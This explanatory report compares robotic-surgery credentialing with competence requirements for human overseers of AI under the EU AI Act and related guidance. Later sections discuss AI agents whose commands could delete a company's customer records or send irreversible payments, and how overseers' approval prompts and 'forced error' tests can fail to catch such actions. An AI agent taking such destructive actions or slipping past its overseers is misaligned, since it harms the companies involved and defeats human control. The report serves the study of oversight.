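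LC-CUSUM can use successes and failures instead of times. *HipSim*, a study of simulated hip-fracture surgery, treated a 10% failure rate as adequate. A trainee gained one point for a success, lost seven for a failure and passed a level at 13 points, so the fastest way to pass was 13 successes in a row. The study accepted a 12% chance that an inadequate trainee would pass within 50 procedures. The test needs only a series of right and wrong results, so it could also score a human overseer's decisions.

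### Dozens of cases, but for what?

In the studies of robotic surgery that Nocera and colleagues reviewed, the median number of cases needed to reach competency was 24 for colon operations (interquartile range 13 to 37) and 28 for rectal operations (15 to 43). If a study gave more than one threshold for the first phase of learning, the reviewers used the lowest, so these medians may be low.

The laparoscopic medians were somewhat higher, at 30 and 38, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even if they are real, they may not show that robotic surgery is easier to learn. Many surgeons who take it up can already do the operation laparoscopically, whereas many early laparoscopic surgeons were learning keyhole techniques from scratch.

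"Competency" in these studies mostly means speed. Operating time was a measure in 79.6% of the analyses. Only 26.9% used conversions (switches from the planned technique to another, usually open surgery), and 23.4% used complications after the operation.

The choice of measure matters because different outcomes level off at different points. Because definitions varied between studies, Nocera and colleagues pooled the laparoscopic and robotic results and looked for points where the trends changed. Operating time levelled off after 38 colonic and 56 rectal operations. The conversion rate levelled off after 62 rectal operations. For colonic surgery, the trend in conversion rate changed at 75 operations, which the paper describes in one place as a plateau and in another as the start of a steeper decline. Major complications of colonic surgery levelled off after 18 operations, then began falling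 again after 67. In rectal surgery, they didn't level off until case 82.

In robotic rectal surgery, which had enough data to be analysed separately, operating time levelled off after 24 operations, but major complications kept falling with no plateau. A hospital that relied on operating time would therefore declare the learning phase over while patients' results were still improving.

The complication figures are not very reliable, though. For robotic rectal surgery, the median rate of major complications was 10.3% in the first learning phase, 7.4% in the second and 15.9% in the third. The reviewers had limited data, and experienced surgeons may take on harder patients, which could hide an improvement in skill.

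#### Hernias and hysterectomies

The number of cases required varies widely, even for a single, common operation. *Learning curve of robotic-assisted transabdominal preperitoneal inguinal hernia repair (r-TAPP)* (Brucchi, Stanco and colleagues, 2026) found seven studies of one type of robotic groin-hernia repair. The learning phase ended after 12 to 138 operations, with a median of 32.

The two extremes are based on different measures. The 12 comes from a surgeon with extensive laparoscopic experience and is based only on time at the console. The 138 also takes complications into account, which is a more demanding test. That surgeon had already done about 150 laparoscopic hernia repairs and 40 robotic operations, so inexperience doesn't obviously explain the high number. His series was also long, at 371 operations, and a longer series can push the peak later, as it did for the invented surgeon.

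One of the seven studies compared an expert in robotic bowel surgery with a trainee, neither of whom had done keyhole hernia repairs before. The trainee's times stabilised after 20 cases and the expert's after 35, and the study attributed the difference to the trainee's mentoring. But the trainee's median time after stabilising was 65 minutes, compared with the expert's 67 minutes during the learning phase and 52 afterwards. A hospital that compared only the case numbers would conclude that the trainee was the better learner and miss that the expert was still considerably faster.

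The number of cases required can also depend on which complications researchers count. An article on robotic hysterectomy in MDedge used CUSUM with acceptable and unacceptable complication rates. When the authors counted complications during surgery and in the six weeks afterwards, a surgeon would need 44 cases on average to show acceptable performance, though their own two surgeons did so in 21 and 14. They considered complications during surgery the best sign of skill, and counting only those raised the average to 91. They advised against treating their findings as a blanket mark of proficiency.

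### Cancer outcomes and hundreds of cases

Patients care more about whether their cancer comes back than about how long the operation took. The best-known evidence on how recurrence varies with a surgeon's experience comes from open (non-robotic) prostate removal. *The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Bianco and colleagues, 2007) compared patients' recurrence rates with the number of these operations their surgeon had previously done. The main analyses covered 7,765 men treated at four US academic institutions between 1987 and 2003, according to *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* (Vickers and Cronin, 2010).

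Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Outcome of Prostate Cancer Surgery Depends on the Experience of the Surgeon* reports that the five-year risk of recurrence was 17.9% if the surgeon had done 10 previous operations and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250. The researchers counted a recurrence when a patient's level of PSA, a protein that prostate tissue produces, rose above 0.4 nanograms per millilitre. The difference amounts to about one extra recurrence for every 14 men whom the less experienced surgeons treated. Patients' results kept improving long after the few dozen cases at which operating times tend to level off.

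Part of this pattern could arise without any learning if weak surgeons attract few patients and give up early, because they would then be counted only among the inexperienced. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis using only surgeons who had completed at least 100 operations. Vickers and Cronin also report that recurrence rates differed among surgeons with similar experience. Surgeons without fellowship training (an extra period of specialist training) started with results similar to those of fellowship-trained surgeons but did not improve with experience.

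#### Does the same hold for robots?

In *The Surgical Learning Curve for Biochemical Recurrence After Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy*, Bravi, Dell'Oglio, Vickers and colleagues (2023) studied 8,101 patients of 46 robotic surgeons and found no statistically significant relationship between a surgeon's experience and recurrence. About 82% of patients were free of recurrence after five years if their surgeon had done 10 previous robotic operations, and about 84% if the surgeon had done 1,000.

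The authors suggest that robotic prostate surgery may be easier to learn, or that simulators and structured courses now prepare surgeons better. If training is the reason, that would be good news for credentialing, but they had no information on how the 46 surgeons had trained. They also excluded surgeons with fewer than 20 of these operations in their careers, so anyone who tried the robot and soon gave up is missing. Among men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate, experience did have a statistically significant relationship with recurrence.

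A second study by many of the same researchers did find a long learning curve for robotic surgery, but for a different outcome. *Positive Surgical Margins After Anterior Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (Bravi, Dell'Oglio, Piazza and colleagues, 2023) measured how often pathologists found cancer at the edge of the tissue the surgeon had removed. Among 13,090 patients, the probability was 26% for a surgeon with 10 previous robotic operations, 21% with 250, 18% with 500 and 14% with 2,000. Bravi and colleagues put the plateau at around 500 operations.

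Cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, called a positive margin, may mean that the surgeon left some behind, but it predicts recurrence imperfectly. In the open-surgery data, surgeons' rates of positive margins did not closely match their recurrence rates. The two robotic studies are therefore compatible. Surgeons seem to get better at removing the tumour with a clean edge over hundreds of operations, but it remains unclear how much this protects patients from recurrence.

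Surgeons experienced in open surgery can still get worse results when they start robotic surgery. *Analysis of the Learning Curve of Surgeons without Previous Experience in Laparoscopy* (Lott, Siqueira and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study of a surgeon who had done more than 3,000 open prostate removals. His first robotic patients did worse than his open-surgery patients on sexual function, continence and surgical margins, though this soon reversed. His robotic results levelled off after 226 cases for recurrence, 330 for sexual function and 484 for margins.

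### What a fixed count can and cannot establish

The 42 hospital policies average 3.24 proctored cases. The medians for robotic bowel surgery are seven to nine times that number, and the plateau for margins is more than a hundred times that number.

A proctoring requirement and a learning-curve threshold measure different things, so this doesn't prove that hospitals clear surgeons too early. A hospital needs to know when a surgeon is safe enough to operate without a colleague watching. Learning-curve studies estimate when she stops improving. She may be safe well before that, partly because she can usually fall back on the conventional operation. If hospitals proctored every case until performance levelled off, they would probably run out of proctors.

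Still, a clean record over five cases is weak evidence of safety, whether or not a proctor is watching. To rule out a complication rate of 5% or more at the conventional 95% confidence level, a hospital would need 59 operations in a row without the complication. The simulated hip surgery in *HipSim* required 13 straight successes, even though its designers accepted a fair number of mistaken passes.

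A hospital that clears a surgeon after five cases relies on the proctor to notice problems such as rough handling of tissue or a narrowly avoided injury. The proctor's skill matters much more than whether the policy requires three cases or five.

Raising the requirement to 28 would give surgeons more supervised practice, but the count still wouldn't measure skill, because some surgeons would be ready long before case 28 and others would need more. An easy operation on a slim patient also counts the same as a difficult one, and a surgeon who is one case short has a reason to use the robot on a patient who doesn't need it.

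Surgeons who have done the same number of cases can still perform very differently. In a study by Bakr and colleagues, two lung surgeons each did 99 operations with the same robot at the same hospital, and both averaged 224 minutes. One switched to another technique in 35 operations and the other in 6. The difference remained when the researchers compared only patients without internal scarring, so harder cases don't seem to explain it.

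It isn't obvious which surgeon a hospital should prefer. The one who converted often seems to have done so early, and his converted patients stayed in hospital for an average of 3.9 days, compared with 8.8 days for the other surgeon's six converted patients. A reviewer would have to look at the individual decisions to know whether the first surgeon gave up too easily or the second persisted too long.

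Requiring a fixed number of cases ensures that a surgeon has had a chance to learn, and it keeps out people with no practice. It works reasonably well as a minimum before assessment. Without the assessment, the hospital knows that the surgeon has done the operations but not how well.

### Total experience and annual volume

Learning-curve studies generally count all the operations a surgeon has ever done (her accumulated experience), while hospitals' renewal rules count how many she does in a year (her annual volume).

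Suppose one surgeon has done 300 robotic operations over 15 years but now does only four a year, and another has done 40, all in the past year. Stony Brook requires ten cases in two years for renewal, so the second surgeon would meet the case requirement and the first would not. Stony Brook may be right, since skills can fade. But the prostate studies can't show whether it is, because the researchers measured experience as the total number of previous operations, counting one from ten years ago as much as one from last week.

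Annual volume also determines how long a surgeon spends on the early part of the curve. At Stony Brook's minimum of five cases a year, she would need more than five years to reach the median of 28 for robotic rectal surgery, even if all her robotic cases were rectal operations. At Deaconess's minimum of ten a year, she would need almost three years. Reaching 250 operations at ten a year would take 25 years, which is most of a career.

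Low volumes like these were once normal in prostate surgery. Lott and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 80% of American surgeons performed fewer than ten prostate removals in 2005, and that only about 4% would reach 250 within ten years. They recommend concentrating these operations in fewer centres. The figures date from the early days of robotic surgery, so the percentages may have changed.

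A surgeon who has passed a threshold can also get worse. The hysterectomy article in MDedge says proficiency "waxes and wanes", and lists low volume, lack of sleep and new staff among the possible reasons for a rise in complications. A hospital could use LC-CUSUM to decide when a surgeon has become good enough, then switch to an ordinary CUSUM with an outside standard to detect later decline. Both methods require a record of how each operation went. If the hospital kept only a case log, it would keep renewing a surgeon whose results were getting worse, as long as she did enough operations.

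## Whether credentialing makes robotic surgery safer

People who defend credentialing can mean that training improves surgeons' performance on simulators, that surgeons with better measured skill have fewer complications, or that patients do better when hospitals require a credential. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. A surgeon could master the simulator and operate no better on patients. Even if more skilled surgeons have fewer complications, a credential could make no difference because almost everyone passes or because it records attendance rather than skill.

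### Training and simulator performance

Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery is a basic-skills course that 66 experts from surgical societies helped to design. Trainees practise seven tasks, such as tying knots and cutting, until they reach a benchmark based on experts' performance. This is called proficiency-based training. The usual alternative is to stop after a fixed number of hours or repetitions.

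*Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) Skills Curriculum* (Satava, Stefanidis and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of the course with 123 surgeons, most of them still in training, at 12 institutions. Three groups took the course, each on a different simulator. A fourth group, the control, took whatever robotic training was available locally, which at 11 of the 12 institutions included at least part of the manufacturer's curriculum. Before and after training, the surgeons used a real da Vinci robot to perform five similar tasks on bird tissue. Raters scored videos of the tasks without knowing the surgeon's group or whether the video came from before or after training.

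All four groups cut their times by 32% to 40% and their errors by 47% to 55%. But the groups that took the course did not do significantly better than the control group on either measure. Since every group had some training, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the same test twice.

Satava and colleagues still conclude that the course is effective, because some subgroups beat the controls after statistical adjustment. They had a reason to adjust, since only 99 surgeons finished and the control group ended up with ten fully trained surgeons, while the other groups had three or four each. But the subgroups were tiny. One of the favourable results compares four fellows who trained on a physical dome with two fellows in the control group. Intuitive paid for the trial but had no part in designing it, according to the paper.

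Raters in the trial agreed 82% to 97% of the time when they used a checklist of specific errors. They agreed only 40% to 67% of the time when they used GEARS, a scale for broad qualities such as dexterity and efficiency, even though they had practised together beforehand. This is probably a concern for hospitals that ask a single proctor to score a surgeon on broad categories.

A smaller trial found a clearer advantage for proficiency-based training. In *Proficiency-based progression training for robotic surgery skills training* (2022), 36 junior residents with no robotic experience learned to stitch and tie knots with a robot. Twelve of the 18 who had proficiency-based training reached the benchmark at the final assessment, compared with 3 of the 18 who had traditional training. The proficiency-based group roughly halved its errors, from 18.3 to 8.9, while the traditional group barely improved,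 from 15.9 to 15.4. Six residents in the proficiency-based group still fell short, and a certificate of attendance would not have distinguished them from the 12 who reached the benchmark.

Some trials outside robotic surgery have had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis on the Impact of Proficiency-based Progression*, by Mazzone, Puliatti and colleagues, pooled eight randomised trials of keyhole surgery, nerve blocks and other procedures, with 151 trainees in total, and found about 60% fewer errors with proficiency-based training. Anthony Gallagher, who helped to develop the method, is an author of both this review and the trial by Satava and colleagues. But *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education*, a review of 30 trials, found that simulation improved skill but that training to a benchmark worked no better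 than a fixed number of repetitions.

Only three of those 30 trials reported anything about patients. *The impact of surgical simulation on patient outcomes* (Meling and Meling, 2020) reviewed 19 trials that followed doctors from the simulator to real patients. Four recorded patients' outcomes, and one of those showed an effect. In that trial, residents practised for keyhole hernia repair until they could finish a task in under two minutes twice in a row. Their patients had fewer complications and overnight stays than the control group's, though hernias came back about as often in both groups.

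A later trial gives some further support. *Effect of Simulation-based Training on Surgical Proficiency and Patient Outcomes* enrolled 94 urology residents who were learning to pass a telescope up to the kidney. Patients of the residents who trained on simulators had fewer serious complications, according to Hokkaido University's *Simulation training helps hone advanced surgical skills, international trial finds*.

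Simulation can therefore help patients, at least for some procedures, but neither of these trials involved a robot. For robotic curricula, the systematic review *Current standards for training in robot assisted surgery and endourology* found only preclinical evidence, from tests on simulators, models or animal tissue.

### Measured skill and patients' results

The best-known evidence that surgeons' skill matters for patients comes from weight-loss surgery. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit one video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared the ratings with complication rates from a registry of 10,343 patients, adjusting for patients' risk.

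Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter, a difference of about one complication for every 11 patients. The lowest-rated surgeons' patients also died more often (0.26% compared with 0.05%), and their operations took 39 minutes longer on average.

These differences are large, given that each rating was based on a single video the surgeon chose. All 20 were practising bariatric surgeons, so their hospitals had presumably granted them all privileges for this kind of work, but the hospitals' checks still left a nearly threefold difference in complications. A video test might have found the weaker surgeons, but the study doesn't show what would have happened if hospitals had then retrained or excluded them. Each of the two groups had only five surgeons, so another difference between the groups, such as the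 quality of their teams, could also explain part of the result.

Skill in one operation may not predict results in another, either. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared 20 surgeons' skill ratings for gastric bypass with their complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy, a different weight-loss operation. The top-rated surgeons were faster but no safer. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top quarter, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter responding to Birkmeyer and colleagues, had already warned that their finding might not apply to less standardised operations. This supports granting privileges one procedure at a time and casts doubt on a general certificate of surgical skill.

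#### Movement data from Japan

Surgical robots record how surgeons move, and using these records to measure skill might take less work than asking ten colleagues to watch a video. *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, published in 2026, analysed 98 prostate removals by 16 surgeons at Kobe University Hospital. The researchers recorded the position of each hand once a second while the surgeon stitched the bladder to the urethra, then compared surgeons who held Japan's proctor certificate with those who did not.

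Certified proctors moved differently and worked faster, but their patients did not have clearly better results.

| Outcome | Certified proctors (68 operations) | Other surgeons (30 operations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to join bladder and urethra | 45.5 minutes | 67.8 minutes | Yes |
| Average time at the console | 228 minutes | 281 minutes | Yes |
| Average blood loss | 151 ml | 203 ml | No |
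| Leaks from the join | 4 (5.9%) | 1 (3.3%) | No |
| Patients not using pads after 3 months | 46.2% | 23.3% | No (p = 0.058) |
| Patients not using pads after 6 months | 58.5% | 53.3% | No |

The study recorded only five leaks in total, so it could easily have missed a real difference in safety. Some movement measurements correlated with blood loss, but they explained only about 7% to 11% of its variation.

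The attempt to identify proctors automatically also had mixed success. A model that used 25 measurements scored about 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when its training data included other operations by the same surgeons, but 0.57 when it didn't. The model had apparently learned to recognise individuals more than expertise, which would make it useless for judging a new applicant. A single measurement, how often the speed of the left hand peaked, scored 0.87 on unfamiliar surgeons. The researchers say even the simpler models need testing elsewhere before anyone uses them for credentialing.

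### Requiring a credential

There is much less research on whether the requirement itself helps patients. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)* examined how credentialing affects patients' clinical outcomes, compared with no credentialing. Its working group searched six databases, with no limits on date or language, and searched again in September 2023. It found no data linking credentialing to clinical outcomes.

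The group recommended only that hospitals "could" consider credentialing. It called this recommendation conditional and graded the evidence as very low, the lowest of four levels. The recommendation rested on expert opinion, including a Delphi survey. The group strongly recommended simulation despite similarly weak evidence, so the experts were apparently less sure about credentialing. They made no recommendation on whether supervised training to a set standard improves operations or patients' outcomes in robotic bowel surgery.

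The lack of data doesn't show that credentialing fails, but it leaves only indirect comparisons as evidence. A recent one from Japan shows how little these can reveal.

Japan's Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System assesses how well surgeons perform keyhole surgery. Surgeons originally needed this qualification to operate with a robot. Since March 2020, surgeons without it have been allowed to do so if they have assisted at 20 or more robotic operations and a certified proctor guides them. *Safety and Learning Curve of Robotic Rectal Surgery* (Saito, Kotake and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 robotic rectal operations by two young surgeons without the qualification with 143 by three surgeons who had it, all at one hospital.

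The unqualified surgeons took longer, with a median of 334 minutes compared with 285 for the qualified surgeons. But a smaller share of their patients had complications, 2 of 35 (6%) compared with 14 of 143 (10%). This difference was not statistically significant, and it is not a good reason to think patients are safer with an unqualified surgeon.

Two complications in 35 operations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%, so the unqualified surgeons could be much safer than their colleagues or nearly twice as dangerous. Only two surgeons performed all 35 operations, and they may not be typical.

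A certified proctor was present for every operation in both groups, gave the less experienced surgeons more guidance and intervened when necessary. The two young surgeons had also done at least 30 hours of simulator training, and one had assisted at 61 robotic operations and the other at 22. The study therefore compares one set of safeguards with another, and can't show what would happen if a hospital dropped the qualification without replacing it.

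The younger surgeons may also have had easier patients, because qualified surgeons generally took the more complex cases. Saito and colleagues excluded several types of complex operation, but this may not have removed the difference. The younger surgeons also joined a more experienced team, because the hospital had already done 146 robotic rectal operations by the time they started. Saito and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems but did not adjust for them.

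### Deciding without the evidence

Hospitals have to decide who can operate before better data exist, and they have a reasonable argument for checking surgeons' competence. Surgeons vary in skill, skill seems to affect complications in at least some operations, and a good assessment could find people who need more training. The danger is also concentrated in a surgeon's early cases, when a proctor can most easily prevent harm. Even the surgeon who had done more than 3,000 open prostate removals had worse results with his first robotic patients.

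Credentialing also makes someone responsible for the decision to let a surgeon use the robot. If the surgeon injures a patient, the hospital's records should show who approved the surgeon and why. The hospital can then examine and correct that decision, which has some value even if complication rates stay the same.

The cost argument depends on what the hospital checks. Reading a case log is cheap, but *Randomised trial on the economic impact of proficiency‐based progression* (Puliatti, Rodriguez Peñaranda and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of training to a benchmark at €14,139 per trainee in a group of 12, twice as much as conventional training. The costs were equal at 25 trainees, and at 500 the benchmark training cost less than half as much in total (€1.69 million compared with €3.53 million). Few hospitals will have 25 new robotic surgeons at once, so most would probably need to share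 a programme to save money.

Strict requirements can also limit access to robotic surgery. Harris and colleagues give the example of a robot that does 375 operations a year on a normal weekday schedule, enough for ten surgeons to operate about once a week. A high annual minimum would favour surgeons who already have regular time on the robot, and hospitals with fewer patients might not be able to offer robotic surgery at all. Whether patients lose out depends on how far they would have to travel and how good the conventional operation is.

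Credentialing paperwork takes time from the people best able to judge surgery. Birkmeyer and colleagues needed at least 200 ratings to assess 20 surgeons on one operation each. If a hospital collects forms that nobody studies, it spends staff time on credentialing with little chance of a benefit.

False assurance is arguably a worse problem, because it could make credentialing harmful. A committee that sees a certificate may stop asking how the surgeon operates, and colleagues may be slower to raise concerns about a surgeon the hospital has approved. Harris and colleagues note that in many institutions, certification by manufacturers still dominates early robotic experience, especially for senior surgeons. The manufacturers benefit when more surgeons use their robots.

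The argument for credentialing is therefore strongest for checks that look directly at a surgeon's early operations.

### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing study would randomise hospitals to three groups. The first would keep its current policies. The second would require new robotic surgeons to reach a simulator benchmark, pass a blinded video review and have their early results monitored. The third would offer the same training and feedback but let surgeons operate whether or not they passed. Comparing the last two groups would show whether requiring surgeons to pass improves safety beyond the training and feedback alone.

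The main outcome should be major complications, and researchers should include every patient who has the operation, whatever the technique. Otherwise a hospital with strict credentialing could appear safer just because it had moved its difficult patients from robotic to open surgery.

If 10% of patients have a major complication and the credential reduces this to 8%, such a trial would need about 6,400 patients across two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Saito and colleagues had 178 patients. In practice the trial would need more than 6,400, because patients at the same hospital share surgeons and staff.

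Comparing hospitals with strict and lenient policies would be cheaper, but careful hospitals may adopt stricter policies and also be safer for other reasons. Japan's 2020 rule change has a similar problem, because the unqualified surgeons could start only with a proctor and robotic teams were gaining experience at the same time.

Researchers may be able to test the effect of credentialing in the United States. SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, acquired Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery in 2025 and plans to develop it along the lines of its existing laparoscopic programme, according to *Training benchmarks for the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery virtual reality tasks*. If hospitals begin to require the programme, they could do so in random order over several years until every hospital has the requirement. Researchers could compare hospitals that had started with those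 still waiting.

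## What law and existing certificates ask of AI overseers

The most detailed legal requirement for competent AI overseers is in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in some AI decisions, but less specifically. Like the Medicare rule for US hospitals, the Act requires competent people but leaves the criteria largely to the institution. It doesn't specify an exam, training hours or a minimum amount of practice.

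### Who has to do what

The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. Suppose a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a bank uses it to hire staff. The Act classes this use as high-risk, so both companies have duties.

Under Article 14, the software firm must design the program so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The firm can build in oversight measures, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the bank to take. Under Article 26(2), the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

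*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that assigning competent people is the only explicit oversight duty the Act places on deployers. The bank must also follow the software firm's instructions, but the paper argues that this doesn't clearly oblige it to set up a complex oversight process. A court could read that duty more broadly. If the paper is right, though, the quality of oversight depends heavily on the people the bank picks.

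The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities.

### The abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do. This is a requirement for the system's design, so a provider can meet it without examining any overseers. But the list is also the closest thing in the Act to a job description for overseers, and most of it could be turned into a test.

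| What the overseer must be able to do | What a test could measure | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Knowledge of known weaknesses; the share of planted faults the person notices | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Remain aware of automation bias | How often the person accepts a wrong output | Whether the person stays alert after months of routine work |
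| Interpret the output correctly | Answers about sample outputs whose meaning is known | Outputs that experts interpret differently |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Decisions in simulated cases | Whether a manager would support the decision |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Speed and success in a stopping drill | Whether the person would recognise when to stop it |

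The Act requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. An employer could check this with a written question, but someone who can define automation bias may still accept a wrong answer from the machine. In a randomised study cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), 40 clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament tears from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

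Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators can't directly see whether an overseer is capable. They can see that a company assigned and trained someone, which he considers poor evidence of ability. This fairly describes what a regulator would learn from a company's files, but testing can reveal more. The MRI study, for example, measured automation bias by giving clinicians cases with known answers.

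### Later dates and a weaker literacy duty

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

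Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same model. A bank that installed an unchanged copy of a 2027 hiring program in 2029 would apparently have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. AI agents change often, so their exemptions may not last long, depending on what counts as a significant change.

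EU law treats AI in machinery separately. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must add requirements to machinery law based on Article 14 and several other articles, but not on Article 26. A factory could therefore buy a machine designed for human oversight and have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to oversee it, though other safety law may require one.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers all providers and deployers, not just those with high-risk systems. They previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the new text, they must take measures to support its development but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A company could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some employees learned little from it.

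The legislators reasoned that strict obligations did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones. That seems reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but Article 4, as changed by the Omnibus, can't serve as the legal basis for certifying overseers. Article 26(2), which the Omnibus did not change, still could. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could eventually explain what "necessary competence" means.

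### Does the Act cover someone who approves a coding agent's actions?

Apart from the literacy duty, the EU AI Act probably sets no competence requirements for people who oversee most AI agents. WatersTechnology's *EU AI Act leaves agents in regulatory limbo* points out that the Act originally did not mention agents. The Omnibus added "Agentic AI" only to a list of codes that describe which kinds of AI an assessment body is qualified to check. An agent still normally counts as an AI system, but the oversight requirements in Articles 14 and 26 apply only if the system is high-risk.

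Whether Article 26(2) applies depends mainly on what the agent is for. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice, but not software development. Article 26(2) would therefore cover a recruiter who approves an agent's rejections of job applicants, but not a developer who approves commands while an agent builds a shopping website, even if one of those commands could delete the company's customer records.

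A company can also move from one category to the other. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises documents until somebody connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. If a company changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, it becomes the provider under the Act and has to meet the design requirements in Article 14 as well as find a competent overseer.

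General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers may not know what customers will use them for. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such uses are feasible.

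Read literally, this could make a general-purpose agent high-risk even for a customer who uses it only to write code. That customer's approvers would then fall under Article 26(2). It's unclear whether the Commission intends this. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't be binding.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but companies can't avoid the Act's other rules for these systems by adding a person who approves every decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* explains.

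Even where the Act covers an agent, Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14(4) suits it poorly. The article relies on a person being able to follow what the system is doing, stop it and reverse its output. An agent may act too fast for anyone to follow, and an overseer can't recall an email or a payment once it has gone through. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has predicted what should trigger it. Permission prompts avoid part of this problem, but they depend on the person recognising harmful actions, which Article 14(4) covers only in general terms, as detecting anomalies.

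### Official guidance and draft standards

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published more practical advice in a guide (AESIA, 2025). The guide isn't legally binding, and the agency planned to update it after the Omnibus. AESIA says overseers need proper training in the work the AI system supports, so a person who checks an AI system's insulin doses should know about insulin as well as AI. It doesn't recommend a particular degree, licence or amount of experience.

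The training should also cover the system's design, the screens used to monitor it and the management of its risks. AESIA recommends an evaluation to confirm that people have learned the material. In its insulin-pump example, the evaluation continues while the system is in use, with special attention when the provider releases a new version. Surgeons usually have to renew their privileges to operate with robots at set intervals. AESIA's approach is arguably better suited to AI, since an update can suddenly change the kinds of mistakes a system typically makes.

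AESIA also proposes testing overseers directly with a "forced error" mode. The system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the organisation records whether people notice. For example, the system might propose an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

Organisations would use this mode before launch and during training, but only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could harm a patient. As a result, the doctors will usually know they are being tested and may check more carefully than they normally would.

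The guide does not set a pass mark or a minimum number of errors. It describes analysing how people respond to the wrong outputs, which would give an organisation the doctors' detection rate. It does not cover their false-alarm rate, which is how often they reject correct outputs.

AESIA recommends that a person normally validate each action of a high-risk system, even when it takes many. The log should record what the system proposed and what the person finally decided, which would show how often the two differed but not which was right.

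European standards bodies are working on a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, companies that follow it can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the standards for high-risk systems were due by the end of 2026, and that most members of the committee writing them come from industry. They also say the accuracy standard offers general metrics and methods but no thresholds for what is accurate enough. If the oversight standard takes the same approach, companies will still have to choose their own pass marks for overseers.

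The Singapore government's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, specifically addresses AI agents. It recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether human oversight is still effective. The guidance covers both coding and hiring agents because it depends on what an action could do, whatever the industry.

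### Professional certificates

Several professional bodies certify people in AI governance. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. Candidates need no previous experience. They take a multiple-choice exam on how AI works, which laws and standards apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. Holders renew the certificate every two years by earning 20 continuing-education credits.

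ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, introduced a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. It is open only to people who already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for information-systems auditors. This resembles Stony Brook's rule that a surgeon must already have privileges for the conventional operation. The exam is again multiple-choice and covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing methods. Holders must complete further education every year.

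Neither exam measures whether a candidate can catch a bad AI action. A multiple-choice question can test whether a candidate knows which control would prevent an agent from deleting a database, but not whether they would notice the dangerous command when it is the fortieth request of the morning. The certificates are for people who write policies and audit organisations, so this isn't a defect, but it would become a problem if an employer used one as proof of competence under Article 26(2).

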